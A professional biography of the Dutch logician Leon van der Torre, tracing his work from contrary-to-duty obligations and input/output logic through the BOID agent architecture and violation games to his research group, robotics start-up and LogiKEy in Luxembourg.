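# Leon van der Torre: a professional biography, from deontic logic in Rotterdam to Luxembourg

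## Studies in Rotterdam and the problem of reasoning about obligations

Leon (Leendert) van der Torre, born in Rotterdam in 1968, is a Dutch computer scientist who works on deontic logic, the formal study of reasoning about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. A short biography from Ruhr University Bochum, *Leon van der Torre*, credits him as a co-founder of input/output logic and BOID. Input/output logic is a framework in which norms turn facts into obligations. BOID is a design for artificial agents whose components are beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires.

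He stayed in Rotterdam until he took his doctorate in February 1997. According to the CV on the University of Luxembourg's page *Prof. Dr. Leon van der Torre*, he spent the next two years at the Max Planck Institute for Computer Science in Saarbrücken and, as a Marie Curie fellow, at the IRIT laboratory in Toulouse. He then worked in Amsterdam, at the Vrije Universiteit and at CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science. He moved to Luxembourg in January 2006. The university's newer profile, *Leon van der Torre* (2024), lists him as full professor in artificial intelligence and vice-head of the Individual and Collective Reasoning group.

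Van der Torre entered Erasmus University Rotterdam in 1986 and studied computer science, which the university housed in its economics faculty. He also took econometrics and philosophy. He received his master's degree in August 1992 and stayed on for a doctorate. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Reasoning about Obligations* (1997), he counts himself lucky to have had two offices, one in the computer science department, which he found ideal for formal methods, and one at EURIDIS, the Erasmus University Research Institute for Decision and Information Systems, where people worked on applications. His formal supervisor was Ronald Lee, who built software for modelling bureaucratic procedures, and his closest collaborator was Yao-Hua Tan, one of two co-supervisors. The logician Marek Sergot, who had co-written one of the puzzles central to the thesis, sat on the committee.

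### Why a computer scientist needed a logic of obligation

EURIDIS, in the port city of Rotterdam, studied trade. In the mid-1990s companies were starting to replace paper documents with electronic data interchange (EDI), standardised messages between their computers. EDI saved time, but it caught on mainly between firms that traded often and over long periods. Firms that wanted to do only a few deals together could not earn back the cost of negotiating the connection. Much of that cost came from agreeing on a trade procedure, the rules for what each party does and when. Software that helped firms with no trading history agree on a procedure would have to reason about those rules.

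In a small example from Van der Torre, a seller makes an offer, a buyer accepts, the seller delivers and the buyer pays. His colleagues drew such procedures as Petri nets, diagrams that a computer can run step by step to look for deadlocks. He objected that these diagrams showed only the ideal course of events. Real procedures spell out at length what counts as misbehaviour and what follows from it, so a model without misbehaviour leaves out a good part of the procedure. The United Nations convention on the international sale of goods requires a party who fails to perform to notify the other side, and makes that party liable for damages if the notice does not arrive within a reasonable time. The duty to notify therefore arises only after a party has failed to perform, and this liability only if the notice also fails to arrive in time.

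He held that a modeller needs deontic logic if, and only if, the aim is to represent violations and the obligations that arise from them. The word "ought" in a text is not reason enough. His example, taken from Andrew Jones and Sergot, is the library regulations of Imperial College London, which allow undergraduates to borrow at most six books. If a designer programs the issuing desk to refuse the seventh, the rule describes how the system behaves and nobody can break it. Jones and Sergot called this regimentation and found it inflexible. It also cannot enforce every rule, since no program can make a student bring a book back on time.

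A logic for trade procedures should also handle exceptions, as when goods must be paid for on delivery but regular customers get some credit. It should distinguish the obligations of buyers, sellers, banks and customs officers. It should also account for time, because obligations have deadlines and arise through acts such as accepting an offer. Van der Torre limited his thesis to violations and exceptions, leaving out agents and time. Yet he called reasoning about obligations among several agents "one of the most interesting challenges" in the field, and he later spent much of his career on it.

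### Ideal worlds

The logic he inherited goes back to 1951, when the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published *Deontic Logic* in the journal *Mind*. Later systems based on it use an operator O, where O(p) means "it ought to be that p". The most familiar of these, standard deontic logic, interprets O with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Some of these worlds are ideal alternatives to the actual world, in which everything is as it should be. O(p) is true in the actual world exactly when p is true in every ideal alternative.

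Three principles generate the whole system on top of ordinary propositional logic (¬ stands for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then"):

- O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)): if it ought to be that p brings q with it, and p ought to be, then q ought to be.
- ¬O(⊥), where ⊥ is any contradiction: the impossible is never obligatory. In terms of worlds, there is always at least one ideal alternative.
- If p is a theorem of logic, so is O(p).

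Two consequences matter for what follows. The first is that obligations can be combined. From O(p) and O(q) one may infer O(p ∧ q), because if p and q each hold in every ideal world, so does p ∧ q. The second is that obligations cannot conflict, since O(p) and O(¬p) together would require an ideal world that contradicts itself. What ought to be the case may not be, so the formula ¬p ∧ O(p), which describes a violation, is consistent. So far the system seems well suited to modelling trade.

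### Drugs and taxes

The difficulty arises in reasoning about what to do after a violation. Van der Torre opens the thesis with two rules: you should not trade drugs, but if you trade drugs, you should pay taxes on it. The second is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies only once another obligation has been violated. A person could easily accept both rules.

Here d stands for "you trade drugs" and t for "you pay tax on the trade". The first rule is O(¬d), so nobody trades drugs in any ideal world. If d is true and the dealer wants to know what to do, standard deontic logic looks to the ideal worlds. The dealer finds no guidance there, because nobody in those worlds has drug proceeds to be taxed. The dealer might even conclude that, ideally, people pay no tax on drugs.

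The fault may lie in leaving the second rule out of the formalisation. One of the two natural ways to add it is O(d → t), with the condition inside the operator. An "if … then" statement of this kind is true whenever its first half is false, and d is false in all the ideal worlds, so O(d → t) already follows from O(¬d). But so does O(d → ¬t). The theory then contains both "it ought to be that if you trade, you pay" and "it ought to be that if you trade, you do not pay", and the dealer cannot derive O(t) from either.

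The other way is d → O(t), with the condition outside the obligation. Since d is true, O(t) follows, so the dealer is now obliged to pay tax. But O(t) means that the tax is paid in the ideal worlds, which contain no drug trade. Combining the two obligations gives O(¬d ∧ t), which means you ought to stay out of the drug trade and pay tax on your dealings in it. If paying tax on a deal presupposes the deal, the ideal worlds must both contain the trade and lack it, and the theory is inconsistent.

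Philosophers had known about this kind of collapse for three decades. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* names Roderick Chisholm, in 1963, as one of the first to address it. In Chisholm's story, a man ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He does not go. With g for going and c for telling them, the four sentences become O(g), O(g → c), ¬g → O(¬c) and ¬g. The first two yield O(c) by deontic detachment, which derives one obligation from another. The last two yield O(¬c) by factual detachment, which derives an obligation from a fact. Repplinger's lecture slides, *Contrary-to-duty Obligations*, call both kinds of inference at least plausible, but together they give a contradiction.

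Rewriting the second sentence as g → O(c) makes the set consistent. Van der Torre thought this missed the point, since O(c) can then no longer be derived, even for a man who has not yet decided whether to go. He remarks that somebody who has never read any deontic logic will probably say the man should tell his neighbours he is coming, and it is then up to the logician to explain why.

### The pragmatic oddity

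Another way to avoid contradiction, popular in the early 1990s, was to treat it as a conflict between norms, let one norm override the other, and carry on with what remained. Logics that do this are defeasible, meaning that a conclusion may be withdrawn when more information arrives. Van der Torre's research started with this approach, but he was unhappy with it early on. In *Violated obligations in a defeasible deontic logic* (1994) he argued that a violated obligation is fundamentally different from a defeated one. In the usual example of defeat, one concludes that a bird flies because birds normally do, then drops that conclusion entirely on learning that the bird is a penguin. In the dealer's case, O(¬d) stops being useful as advice after the deal but remains in force, which is why the dealer can be punished.

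The thesis has a blunter objection, which is that switching norms off whenever the symbols clash treats the symptom ("The term *hack* comes to mind!"). And to show that the symptom is not even always present, he turned to a case from Prakken and Sergot (1996), in *Contrary-to-duty obligations*:

1. You should keep your promise: O(k).
2. If you have not kept your promise, you should apologise: ¬k → O(a).
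3. You have not kept your promise: ¬k.

Lines 2 and 3 give O(a). Adding that to line 1 gives O(k ∧ a), so in every ideal version of the world you keep your promise and also apologise for not keeping it. Henry Prakken and Sergot called this the pragmatic oddity. It contains no formal contradiction, since a person can both keep a promise and utter an apology. A method that repairs theories by detecting contradictions therefore leaves the silly conclusion in place.

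Prakken and Sergot called the result "a bit odd" and the formalisation "not fully adequate". Van der Torre thought this was a major understatement. In his view, a logic that derives O(k ∧ a) cannot represent contrary-to-duty reasoning at all, so he rejected standard deontic logic and several related logics.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from one intuition about promises. One way to resist it is to give up the principle that separate obligations combine into one. Brian Chellas had already done so in a weaker system from 1974, in which O(k) and O(a) can both hold without implying O(k ∧ a). This is a serious drawback for anyone interested in commerce, because a buyer obliged to pay for each of two shipments would no longer be obliged to pay for both.

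One could also separate the two obligations by time. The promise was due yesterday and the apology is due today, so the obligations never apply at the same moment. This works for many everyday cases, but not all, because some contrary-to-duty rules involve no passage of time. Prakken and Sergot found an example in the regulations for a group of holiday cottages: there must be no fence, and if there is a fence, it must be white. Both rules apply to the same fence at the same time, so if they are compatible, something other than time must explain why.

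### Obligations with a condition built in

In all the examples, the second rule was never about ideal worlds. In a follow-up paper, Prakken and Sergot (1996) describe their remedy as reading an obligation relative to a context, so that two obligations that seem to conflict can both hold because they belong to different contexts. Van der Torre's later work depends on an older notation for this. Instead of attaching O to a single statement, it uses O(A|B) to mean "A ought to be the case if B is the case". Logicians borrowed the bar from probability theory, where P(A|B) is the probability of A given B. An unconditional obligation becomes O(A|⊤), where ⊤ is any statement that is always true.

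The dealer's two rules are now O(¬d|⊤) and O(t|d). The notation also allows an exact definition of the troublesome kind of rule. In *Contextual Deontic Logic*, van der Torre and Tan call an obligation contrary-to-duty if its condition is inconsistent with what a primary obligation requires. The tax rule is contrary-to-duty because its condition, d, is inconsistent with the primary obligation's requirement, ¬d.

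A new symbol still leaves open what the formula means. Van der Torre uses a distinction from the logician Richmond Thomason between a judge and an adviser. A judge looks back to the moment when the matter was still open and finds that the dealer chose wrongly. An adviser takes the deal as settled and considers only what the dealer can still do. "You smoke and you should not" can likewise be used to record an offence or to tell somebody to put the cigarette out. Standard deontic logic uses a single set of ideal worlds for both purposes, which works for the judge. The adviser, however, has to compare worlds that are all less than ideal, here the one where the dealer pays tax and the one where he does not, and a division into ideal and non-ideal does not distinguish between them. The Swedish philosopher Bengt Hansson had seen this in 1971, when he wrote that there should be an obligation "to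 make the best out of the sad circumstances". That requires ranking worlds from better to worse, as van der Torre does in his thesis. If the world where the dealer pays tax ranks above the one where he does not, the adviser can tell him to pay.

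## Saarbrücken, Toulouse and Amsterdam, 1997 to 2005

Van der Torre defended his thesis on 27 February 1997. It used a preference-based logic, which relies on a ranking of worlds. Over the next few years, abroad and then in Amsterdam, he came to think that a logic of obligation should start from the norms themselves, and he began designing agents that have to act on them.

According to the CV on his University of Luxembourg page, he worked on qualitative decision theory during his two years abroad, with Jérôme Lang and with Emil Weydert, who later co-founded his research group in Luxembourg. He also began working on input/output logic with the logician David Makinson during this period. He made an entry under the Programming Logics Group in the publication database of the Max-Planck-Institut für Informatik in Saarbrücken, and the institute's *Fourth Biennial Report* (1999) lists "Desires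 and obligations" among that group's topics. In April 1999 he also added his first paper with Makinson, *Input-output logics* (2000), to the database, more than a year before it appeared in the *Journal of Philosophical Logic*.

Ordinary decision theory multiplies the probability of each outcome by a number for how good it is. Qualitative decision theory uses rankings instead, because people can seldom supply the numbers. Ranking situations only by how good they are is not enough. The best situations in which you buy a lottery ticket are those in which you win, so a logic that considers only the best situations would recommend buying. One repair, which van der Torre had begun exploring with Yao-Hua Tan in 1995, adds a second ranking by how normal a situation is. You then compare the most normal situations in which you buy a ticket with the most normal ones in which you don't, and this comparison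 favours not buying. Lang, Weydert and van der Torre published on the logic of desires until 2003. In a related paper, *Diagnosis and decision making in normative reasoning*, van der Torre and Tan (1999) used violations and fulfilments to separate diagnosis from decision-making. Their diagnostic system looks for the smallest set of violations that fits the facts, and an extended version also counts the norms an agent fulfils.

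### Bologna, January 1998

The fourth DEON workshop, part of the main conference series on deontic logic, met at the law faculty in Bologna from 8 to 10 January 1998. Von Wright gave the opening lecture. The next morning Makinson, already known for developing a standard theory of belief change with two others, spoke on what he called the fundamental problem of deontic logic.

The problem goes back to the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen in the 1930s. A command such as "John, leave the room!" is neither true nor false. In the usual sense, only things that can be true or false can serve as premises or conclusions, contradict each other, or be negated or joined by "and". So norms, it seems, cannot have a logic. In their course handout *A Fundamental Problem of Deontic Logic*, van der Torre and Hansen (2008) separate the norm from the sentence that reports it. "John is obliged to leave" is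 true or false, depending on the norms in force. Makinson complained that deontic logicians ignored this distinction by negating norms and giving them truth values in possible worlds. He wanted to rebuild deontic logic without treating norms this way, and held that a logic of norms must take into account the system they belong to.

Van der Torre continued to work on preference-based logics after the meeting, although he summed it up in slides for a 2013 talk at Stanford as the "End of preference based deontic logic". In their own paper at the workshop, he and Tan tried to answer Jørgensen's objection within the preference-based approach by treating a norm as something that changes the hearer's state. The dblp bibliography of computer science lists further papers by him on preference-based logics in 1998 and 1999, and one on contextual deontic logic in 2003. Another of his logics that uses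 a ranking, called two-phase deontic logic, came out in 2000.

In three pages of his thesis, van der Torre attaches to each obligation a label naming the norms it comes from. If O(p) comes from one norm and O(q) from another, O(p ∧ q) carries both labels. A rule of inference can then depend on where an obligation came from, which a ranking of worlds does not show. According to the slides, these pages were the basis of Makinson's 1998 lecture. The bibliography of *Input/Output Logics* lists both the thesis and a 1998 paper by van der Torre on labelled logics, so the connection is real. But when Makinson and van der Torre sketched the history of the idea in 2003, they named Erik Stenius, Carlos Alchourrón, Eugenio Bulygin and Makinson himself, and did not mention the labels. The labels were probably one of several sources of the idea.

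### The case for keeping the ranking

Many linguists kept the ranking. They take the worlds that fit the circumstances nobody can change any more, and rank them by how well they match some set of ideals. "You ought to do p" is true if p holds in all the best worlds. In *The best we can (expect to) get?* (2012), the linguist Kai von Fintel defended this account against several objections, including one that Alf Ross raised in 1941. If you mail a letter in all the best worlds, then you mail it or burn it in all of them. So on this account, "you ought to mail the letter" implies that you ought to mail it or burn it, which people would not accept.

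Von Fintel accepts it. He thinks the second sentence is true but misleading, because a speaker who mentions burning suggests that burning would do. He points out that the suggestion disappears under negation, because "You don't have to wear a tie or a scarf" means that you need wear neither. He accuses critics of dismissing such explanations too eagerly. Van der Torre put this charge on his slides and repeated the words "too eagerly dismiss" beside his complaint that the preference-based logics are hard to axiomatise.

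This is a persuasive answer to Ross, but it doesn't address Makinson's objection, because von Fintel is analysing sentences that report obligations, and both sides agree that those are true or false. The two approaches can also coexist. For example, Xavier Parent, who wrote a handbook chapter on input/output logic with van der Torre, contributed a survey of preference semantics to the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems Volume 2* (2021), which he and van der Torre helped edit.

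### Norms as pairs

Makinson and van der Torre (2003), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, write a norm as a pair (a, x), where a is a condition and x is what the norm requires when the condition holds. Both a and x are ordinary statements, but the pair has no truth value, and you cannot negate it or put it after an "if". A normative system N is a set of such pairs. They give logic the modest role of "secretarial assistant", which means preparing the facts before the norms are applied and drawing out the consequences of what the norms require.

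The simplest operation, simple-minded output, is

out₁(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A))).

Here A is the set of facts and Cn(A) is everything that follows from them in classical logic. N(Cn(A)) contains the requirement x of every norm (a, x) whose condition a is in Cn(A). The outer Cn adds whatever follows from these requirements. With the single norm (d, t), "if you trade drugs, pay tax on the trade", and the fact d, the output is t and its consequences.

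The fact d does not appear in the output, because in input/output logic a fact becomes an obligation only if some norm makes it one. Under the linguists' ranking, where O(A|B) means that A holds in the best B-worlds, O(d|d) is always true, since the best worlds in which you trade drugs are worlds in which you trade drugs.

Three rules generate the same results as out₁:

- Strengthening the input: from (a, x) to (b, x), whenever b implies a.
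- Conjoining outputs: from (a, x) and (a, y) to (a, x ∧ y).
- Weakening the output: from (a, x) to (a, y), whenever x implies y.

The proof that the rules derive every output is short. If x is in the output for a, then x follows from the requirements of some norms whose conditions a implies. One rule strengthens the condition of each of those norms to a, another conjoins their requirements, and a third weakens the result to x.

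The weakening rule brings back Ross's paradox, because a norm to mail a letter yields an obligation to mail it or burn it. Moving to out₁ therefore doesn't help anyone who gave up the ranking because of this paradox. Parent and van der Torre published versions of input/output logic without the weakening rule in 2014.

Two more rules give three stronger operations. The first, reasoning by cases, goes from (a, x) and (b, x) to (a ∨ b, x), where ∨ means "or". The second, cumulative transitivity, lets an output serve as a new input, going from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y) to (a, y). An abstract example in van der Torre's slides shows what these rules add. Put in terms of trade, its three norms are that a seller who ships goods by sea must insure them, a seller who ships them by any other route must insure them, and a seller who insures goods must send the buyer the policy.

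| Operation | Definition | Extra rules | Output if the goods are shipped, route unknown | Output if they go by sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| out₁, simple-minded | Cn(N(Cn(A))) | none | nothing | insure |
| out₂, basic | ⋂{Cn(N(V)) : A ⊆ V, V complete} | cases | insure | insure |
| out₃, reusable | ⋂{Cn(N(B)) : A ⊆ B, B = Cn(B), N(B) ⊆ B} | transitivity | nothing | insure, send policy |
| out₄, basic reusable | ⋂{Cn(N(V)) : A ⊆ V, N(V) ⊆ V, V complete} | both | insure, send policy | insure, send policy |

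The definitions follow Parent, Gabbay and van der Torre. A complete set V is consistent and contains, for every statement, either the statement or its negation. The set of all statements also counts, as a limiting case. For out₂, you fill in the unknown facts in every possible way, apply the norms each time, and keep only the results that appear every time. For out₃ and out₄, you consider only sets that already contain everything the norms require when applied to them.

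Using both extra rules has an odd effect, which van der Torre and Hansen call "ghostly contraposition". Suppose that fragile goods must go in crates and that all other goods must go by lorry. You know only that the goods did not go by lorry. Under out₄, it follows that they must go in crates. The definition of out₄ assumes that people do what the norms require, so it treats goods that did not go by lorry as fragile. This is a bad assumption for a logic meant to handle violations, because somebody may have broken the rule about lorries. Van der Torre and Hansen concluded that one apparently has to choose between reasoning by cases and reusing outputs.

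### What is left after a violation

When the input is d, both of the drug dealer's rules, (⊤, ¬d) and (d, t), apply, since ⊤ is always true. The operation out₁ therefore yields ¬d and t. These are consistent with each other, but ¬d contradicts the input d. The output also contains ¬d ∧ t, the combination that caused problems in standard deontic logic.

Makinson and van der Torre borrowed their remedy from the theory of belief change, where somebody who learns that a belief was false gives up as little as possible. They look for the largest subsets of N whose output is consistent with the input. These subsets form the maxfamily, and their outputs form the outfamily. In the drugs case, the full set and the first norm alone both yield ¬d, which is inconsistent with the input d. The second norm alone yields t, which is consistent with d. The maxfamily therefore has one member, {(d, t)}, and the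 outfamily has one member, Cn(t), so the dealer should pay the tax.

The norm (⊤, ¬d) is left out only when calculating what the dealer should do next. It stays in N, so a judge can still hold the dealer to it, unlike in the logics van der Torre had objected to in 1994, which treat a violated norm as if it no longer applied. Whether to leave the norm out even of this calculation depends on what the dealer can still change. Makinson and van der Torre discuss a cottage that must not have a fence or a dog, but must have a warning sign if there is a dog. They suggest setting aside the ban on fences and dogs if the dog's presence is unalterable, but perhaps not if the dog can be removed.

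Makinson and van der Torre acknowledged a worse difficulty, that the result can depend on how a norm is written. Suppose the cottage must have both a fence and a sign if it has a dog, and it has one. If "no fence and no dog" is a single norm, the method drops it and requires a fence and a sign. If that norm is split into "no fence" and "no dog", which any lawyer would regard as the same rule, there are two largest subsets, one forbidding the fence and the other requiring both fence and sign. A cautious reader, who accepts only what follows from both subsets, can conclude only that if there is a fence there must be a sign. One could split every norm into its smallest parts before starting, but that produces the ambiguity in the original cottage case. They thought splitting norms this way looked "suspiciously like hacking", which is close to the complaint van der Torre had made in his thesis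 about other people's repairs.

In a third joint paper, published in 2003, they turned to permission. Something is negatively permitted if the norms do not forbid it. For positive permission they start from an explicit list of permissions, and one version counts something as permitted if it follows from the obligations together with at most one item on the list. A code can then positively permit things it never mentions without positively permitting everything it does not forbid.

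Makinson and van der Torre left open the problem of when an obligation survives the arrival of a new fact. They thought dropping the strengthening rule altogether was too heavy-handed. Under rational monotony, a more moderate principle, an obligation survives if the new fact was itself permitted. If you must pay on delivery and may collect the goods yourself, you must still pay when you collect them. Xu Li, Liuwen Yu and van der Torre took up the principle in *Rational Monotony in Input/Output Logic* (2025). *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) translates input/output reasoning into satisfiability problems, for which fast programs can determine whether some assignment of true and false makes a formula true. On the underlying philosophical dispute, Goranko (2020) argued that logicians have still not definitively answered whether, or how, formal logic applies to normative reasoning,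 and recalled that von Wright himself was asking in 1991 whether there is a logic of norms at all.

### Amsterdam

Back in the Netherlands, van der Torre worked on the SINS project at the Vrije Universiteit and on ArchiMate at CWI. ArchiMate was about enterprise architecture, which describes how an organisation's activities and computer systems fit together. He and seventeen co-authors proposed a language for such descriptions in a 2003 paper. He then wrote with Frank de Boer, Marcello Bonsangue and others about analysing these descriptions by computer, including how to trace the effects of a change. He is still credited on four chapters of the 2017 edition of the project's textbook, *Enterprise Architecture at Work*.

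He continued to work on logic alongside this. In 2001 the European summer school ESSLLI had a ten-hour course on input/output logic. According to its announcement, his own talk at CWI, *Input-output logic*, would relate the theory to his work on decisions and agents and end with applications to "cognitive agent architectures".

He was working on the BOID architecture, a project he started with Jan Broersen, Mehdi Dastani, Zhisheng Huang and Joris Hulstijn. The five published *The BOID architecture* in 2001. A common design for artificial agents at the time gave them beliefs, desires and intentions. BOID adds obligations as a fourth component, which separates what an agent ought to do from what it wants. The components can then conflict. For example, the drug dealer, modelled as such an agent, believes that he has made a sale, is obliged to pay tax on it, wants to keep the money and already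 intends to spend it on a car.

The designer settles such conflicts by ranking the components, and the ranking defines a type of agent. The dealer pays if he is a social agent, whose obligations override his desires, but not if he is a selfish one, whose desires override his obligations. In a realistic agent, beliefs override everything else, which prevents wishful thinking, such as concluding that the tax bill has been paid because one wants it to be.

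The basic version runs in two phases, first updating the agent's picture of its situation and then producing new intended actions. Van der Torre calls this version "simple-minded" because it only reacts to what happens. The basic output operation has the same name. Deliberation is added to this version as far as time and resources allow. In 2004 he and Dastani extended the design to conflicts involving plans, and in 2005 he published a longer account with Broersen and Dastani.

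A fixed priority between components is crude, since most people will break a small promise for a large benefit but keep a serious one even when it disadvantages them. BOID also starts from obligations the agent already has. By 2003 van der Torre was publishing with Guido Boella of the University of Turin on how agents create norms.

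## Professor in Luxembourg since 2006

Van der Torre became a full professor at the University of Luxembourg in January 2006, when the university was less than three years old. According to the university's *Research Group Individual and Collective Reasoning (ICR)*, he also founded the ICR group that year with Emil Weydert, his co-author on the logic of desires.

He gave his inaugural lecture, "Violation games: a new approach of handling norms in intelligent systems", on 2 May 2007. The idea of violation games came from his work with Guido Boella on normative multi-agent systems, in which interacting agents can follow, break or change norms. Unlike a BOID agent, which has fixed priorities, an agent in a violation game first works out what would happen if it broke the norm.

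### Breaking a norm as a move in a game

Suppose, with invented figures, that a trader owes €1,000 in tax. The fine for not paying is €3,000, tax included, and collecting it costs the tax office €2,000. If the office is certain to notice non-payment, it will pursue the fine because it gains €1,000 by doing so. The trader then does better to pay the tax. If the office notices only one case in five, the expected fine is €600, so the trader does better not to pay.

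The trader can also make the fine too expensive to collect. Suppose he pays €200 to move his money abroad, which raises the cost of collecting the fine to €4,000. The office would then lose €1,000 by pursuing him, so it lets him go even if it knows exactly what he did. He ends up €800 better off than an honest trader.

In *An Attacker Model for Normative Multi-agent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre (2007) write each agent's desires and goals as if-then rules and rank sets of these rules by importance. The rules chain together as in reusable input/output logic. The formal model includes no money or probabilities. It also treats the normative system as an agent, whose beliefs, desires and goals stand for those of the legislators, judges and police who work for it. The would-be violator considers its possible decisions, predicts the system's best response to each, and compares the motivations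 that each outcome would leave unfulfilled.

This leads to a definition of obligation quite unlike those in his earlier logics. An agent has an obligation to do x, with sanction s, if all of the following hold:

- The system wants x and has made it this agent's responsibility.
- If the agent does not do x, the system wants to count that as a violation and then to impose s.
- The system would prefer that there were no violations and no sanctions.
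- The agent does not want s.
- The system is able both to count the violation and to impose s.

The last condition was new in 2007. Boella and van der Torre's earlier games considered only what the players wanted, and adding what they can do introduces new ways to evade a norm. For example, somebody banned from a website can change their IP address so that the system can no longer block them, or attack the site so that the system is too busy to punish anyone.

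Other cases depend only on motives. Some drivers speed because they enjoy it more than they dislike the ticket. A bribe works if the official wants to be paid more than he wants to punish. Boella and van der Torre also cite Cesare Beccaria's argument against the death penalty, that it makes the sanctions for other crimes irrelevant. In another case, an agent deliberately commits a second, lesser offence because the system prefers to punish that one and then drops the first.

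The model relies on strong assumptions about the violator, who must know what the enforcers want and believe that they know what it has decided. Real enforcement also involves many people, who may disagree with one another. Still, the model addresses whether someone will obey a rule, which the logics of the 1990s left out. Those logics could be used to work out that the drug dealer should pay tax on his deal, but not whether he would, and anyone writing rules for an online marketplace needs to know both.

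Two of van der Torre's papers won best-paper awards in 2007. One, written with Boella, was about power in the negotiation of norms. The other, written with Jan Broersen, was about norms and obligations in relation to time and agents, two subjects van der Torre had left out of his thesis.

### The group

ICR studies how individuals and groups reason. Van der Torre explained the difference to the FNR, the Luxembourg National Research Fund, by comparing it to Europe. Each country has its own priorities, perhaps wealth or the environment, but somebody has to reason about the EU as a whole. According to the University of Luxembourg's *About ICR*, the group's research areas include normative multi-agent systems, autonomous agents and computational social choice, which studies how to combine many preferences into one decision.

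The University of Luxembourg's *Computer Science and Communications Activity Report 2017* (2018) lists 22 researchers at ICR, including nine doctoral students and nine postdocs, three of them visiting. That year, ICR organised JURIX, a conference on legal knowledge systems, in Luxembourg, and PRIMA, a conference on multi-agent systems, in Nice. It also coordinated MIREL, a European network on extracting rules from legal texts and reasoning with them.

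Much of the funding came from the FNR, which lists sixteen projects with van der Torre as main applicant, from calls between 2008 and 2022. One of the first two was called "Security games". Two of the sixteen paid for conferences.

He has supervised around 30 postdocs since coming to Luxembourg, according to the FNR, and more than 20 doctoral students, according to his university profile. The University of Luxembourg's *People* shows where many of them went, including Davide Grossi (Groningen), Marija Slavkovik (Bergen) and Marc van Zee (Google). Van der Torre also supervises students in LAST-JD, a joint European doctorate in law, science and technology that has trained more than 100 people.

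Sources differ on whether he still heads the group. His University of Luxembourg profile, last changed in October 2025, lists him as vice-head of both ICR and the AI RoboLab, the robotics laboratory he founded. The group's undated pages, still online in 2026, describe him as its leader. The profile is probably right about the formal title, since a founder is unlikely to be listed as "vice-head" by mistake and group pages easily go out of date.

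ICR celebrated its twentieth anniversary during a summit on logic and AI from 1 to 5 December 2025. The University of Luxembourg's *Schedule* lists Weydert, three of van der Torre's four co-authors on the first BOID paper, and Slavkovik, whose talk was called "Disobedience". Van der Torre's own talk was "Artificial General Intelligence and Law".

### Stanford, Hangzhou, Vienna and a robot

Van der Torre was a visiting scholar at Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information from January to July 2013. He told the FNR that the university's entrepreneurial attitude made him want to try something similar at home. One of his doctoral students, Pouyan Ziafati, already had a suitable subject. Ziafati had won a grant in 2010 to work on programming cognitive robots, according to an FNR article about the resulting robot.

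Another FNR grant, for turning research into products, led to the start-up LuxAI. *Social robots* (2016) names Ziafati as founder and chief executive and Aida Nazarikhorram, a medical doctor, as co-founder. The company planned robots that could practise vocabulary with children or guide stroke patients through their exercises. It became known for QTrobot, which supports autistic children. Van der Torre sits on the board. He insisted on keeping one of the robots for research, although this was not profitable, and his group has used it in work on explainable AI.

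In December 2025 the Luxembourg Institute of Health described a ten-month study of QTrobot's early-years programme with 69 families. The study's partners were still talking about what they would learn from it, and the company's awards and van der Torre's own satisfaction do not show how much the robot helps.

His longest foreign collaboration is with Beishui Liao, a logician at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. From 2014 to 2018 an FNR grant funded their work on arguments in ordinary language, where it is often uncertain what a text claims and which claims it is meant to rebut. Liao's group had fast algorithms for evaluating arguments, and van der Torre's had worked on uncertainty, as FNR's *When computers start understanding misunderstandings* explains. The two then set up a joint laboratory, ZLAIRE, which van der Torre co-directs. ZLAIRE's *Joint research with LCFI* (2019) reports the laboratory's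 launch. He first held a guest professorship at Zhejiang and now has a Bao Yugang chair there, and he spoke at the ceremony in 2023.

In July 2015, he was one of seven researchers elected as fellows of ECCAI, the European AI association now called EurAI, according to Lakemeyer (2015), in *Minutes of the ECCAI 2015 General Assembly Meeting*. He became head of the university's computer science unit in March 2016 and still held the post in 2017, when the unit had more than 150 full-time-equivalent staff.

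He spent a sabbatical in 2020/21 at TU Wien, in the group of the logician Agata Ciabattoni. The two now run LoDEx with Christian Straßer in Bochum, a project about explaining obligations to the people who have them. One of its questions is whether doctors should force a life-saving blood transfusion on a Jehovah's Witness, and why. The University of Luxembourg's *Research* describes the project as combining explanations based on preferences with explanations based on norms. It partly returns to preference-based deontic logic, whose end van der Torre had announced in his Stanford slides.

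### LogiKEy and Jiminy

Deontic logicians have many competing systems but few programs for testing them, because building a theorem prover for even one system is slow, specialist work. In *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) propose using existing provers for higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties as well as things. Their method, LogiKEy, defines deontic operators inside that logic. A statement φ becomes a property of worlds, and "possibly φ" becomes λw.∃v(Rwv ∧ φv), the property that a world w has if φ holds in some world v accessible from it. Similarly, "φ is obligatory" in standard deontic logic becomes λw.∀v(Rwv → φv), where the accessible worlds are the ideal ones. The user adds a legal or ethical theory to the chosen logic, then applies the theory to concrete cases. Programs such as Isabelle/HOL search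 for proofs and counterexamples. If the results are unacceptable, the user can change the theory or replace the underlying logic. One case study applies the method to the EU's data protection regulation, which contains a contrary-to-duty rule: a company must process personal data lawfully, and if it has not, it must erase them. Another formalises a principle of the moral philosopher Alan Gewirth. No program can settle every question in higher-order logic, but Benzmüller and his co-authors found that this was often not a problem in practice.

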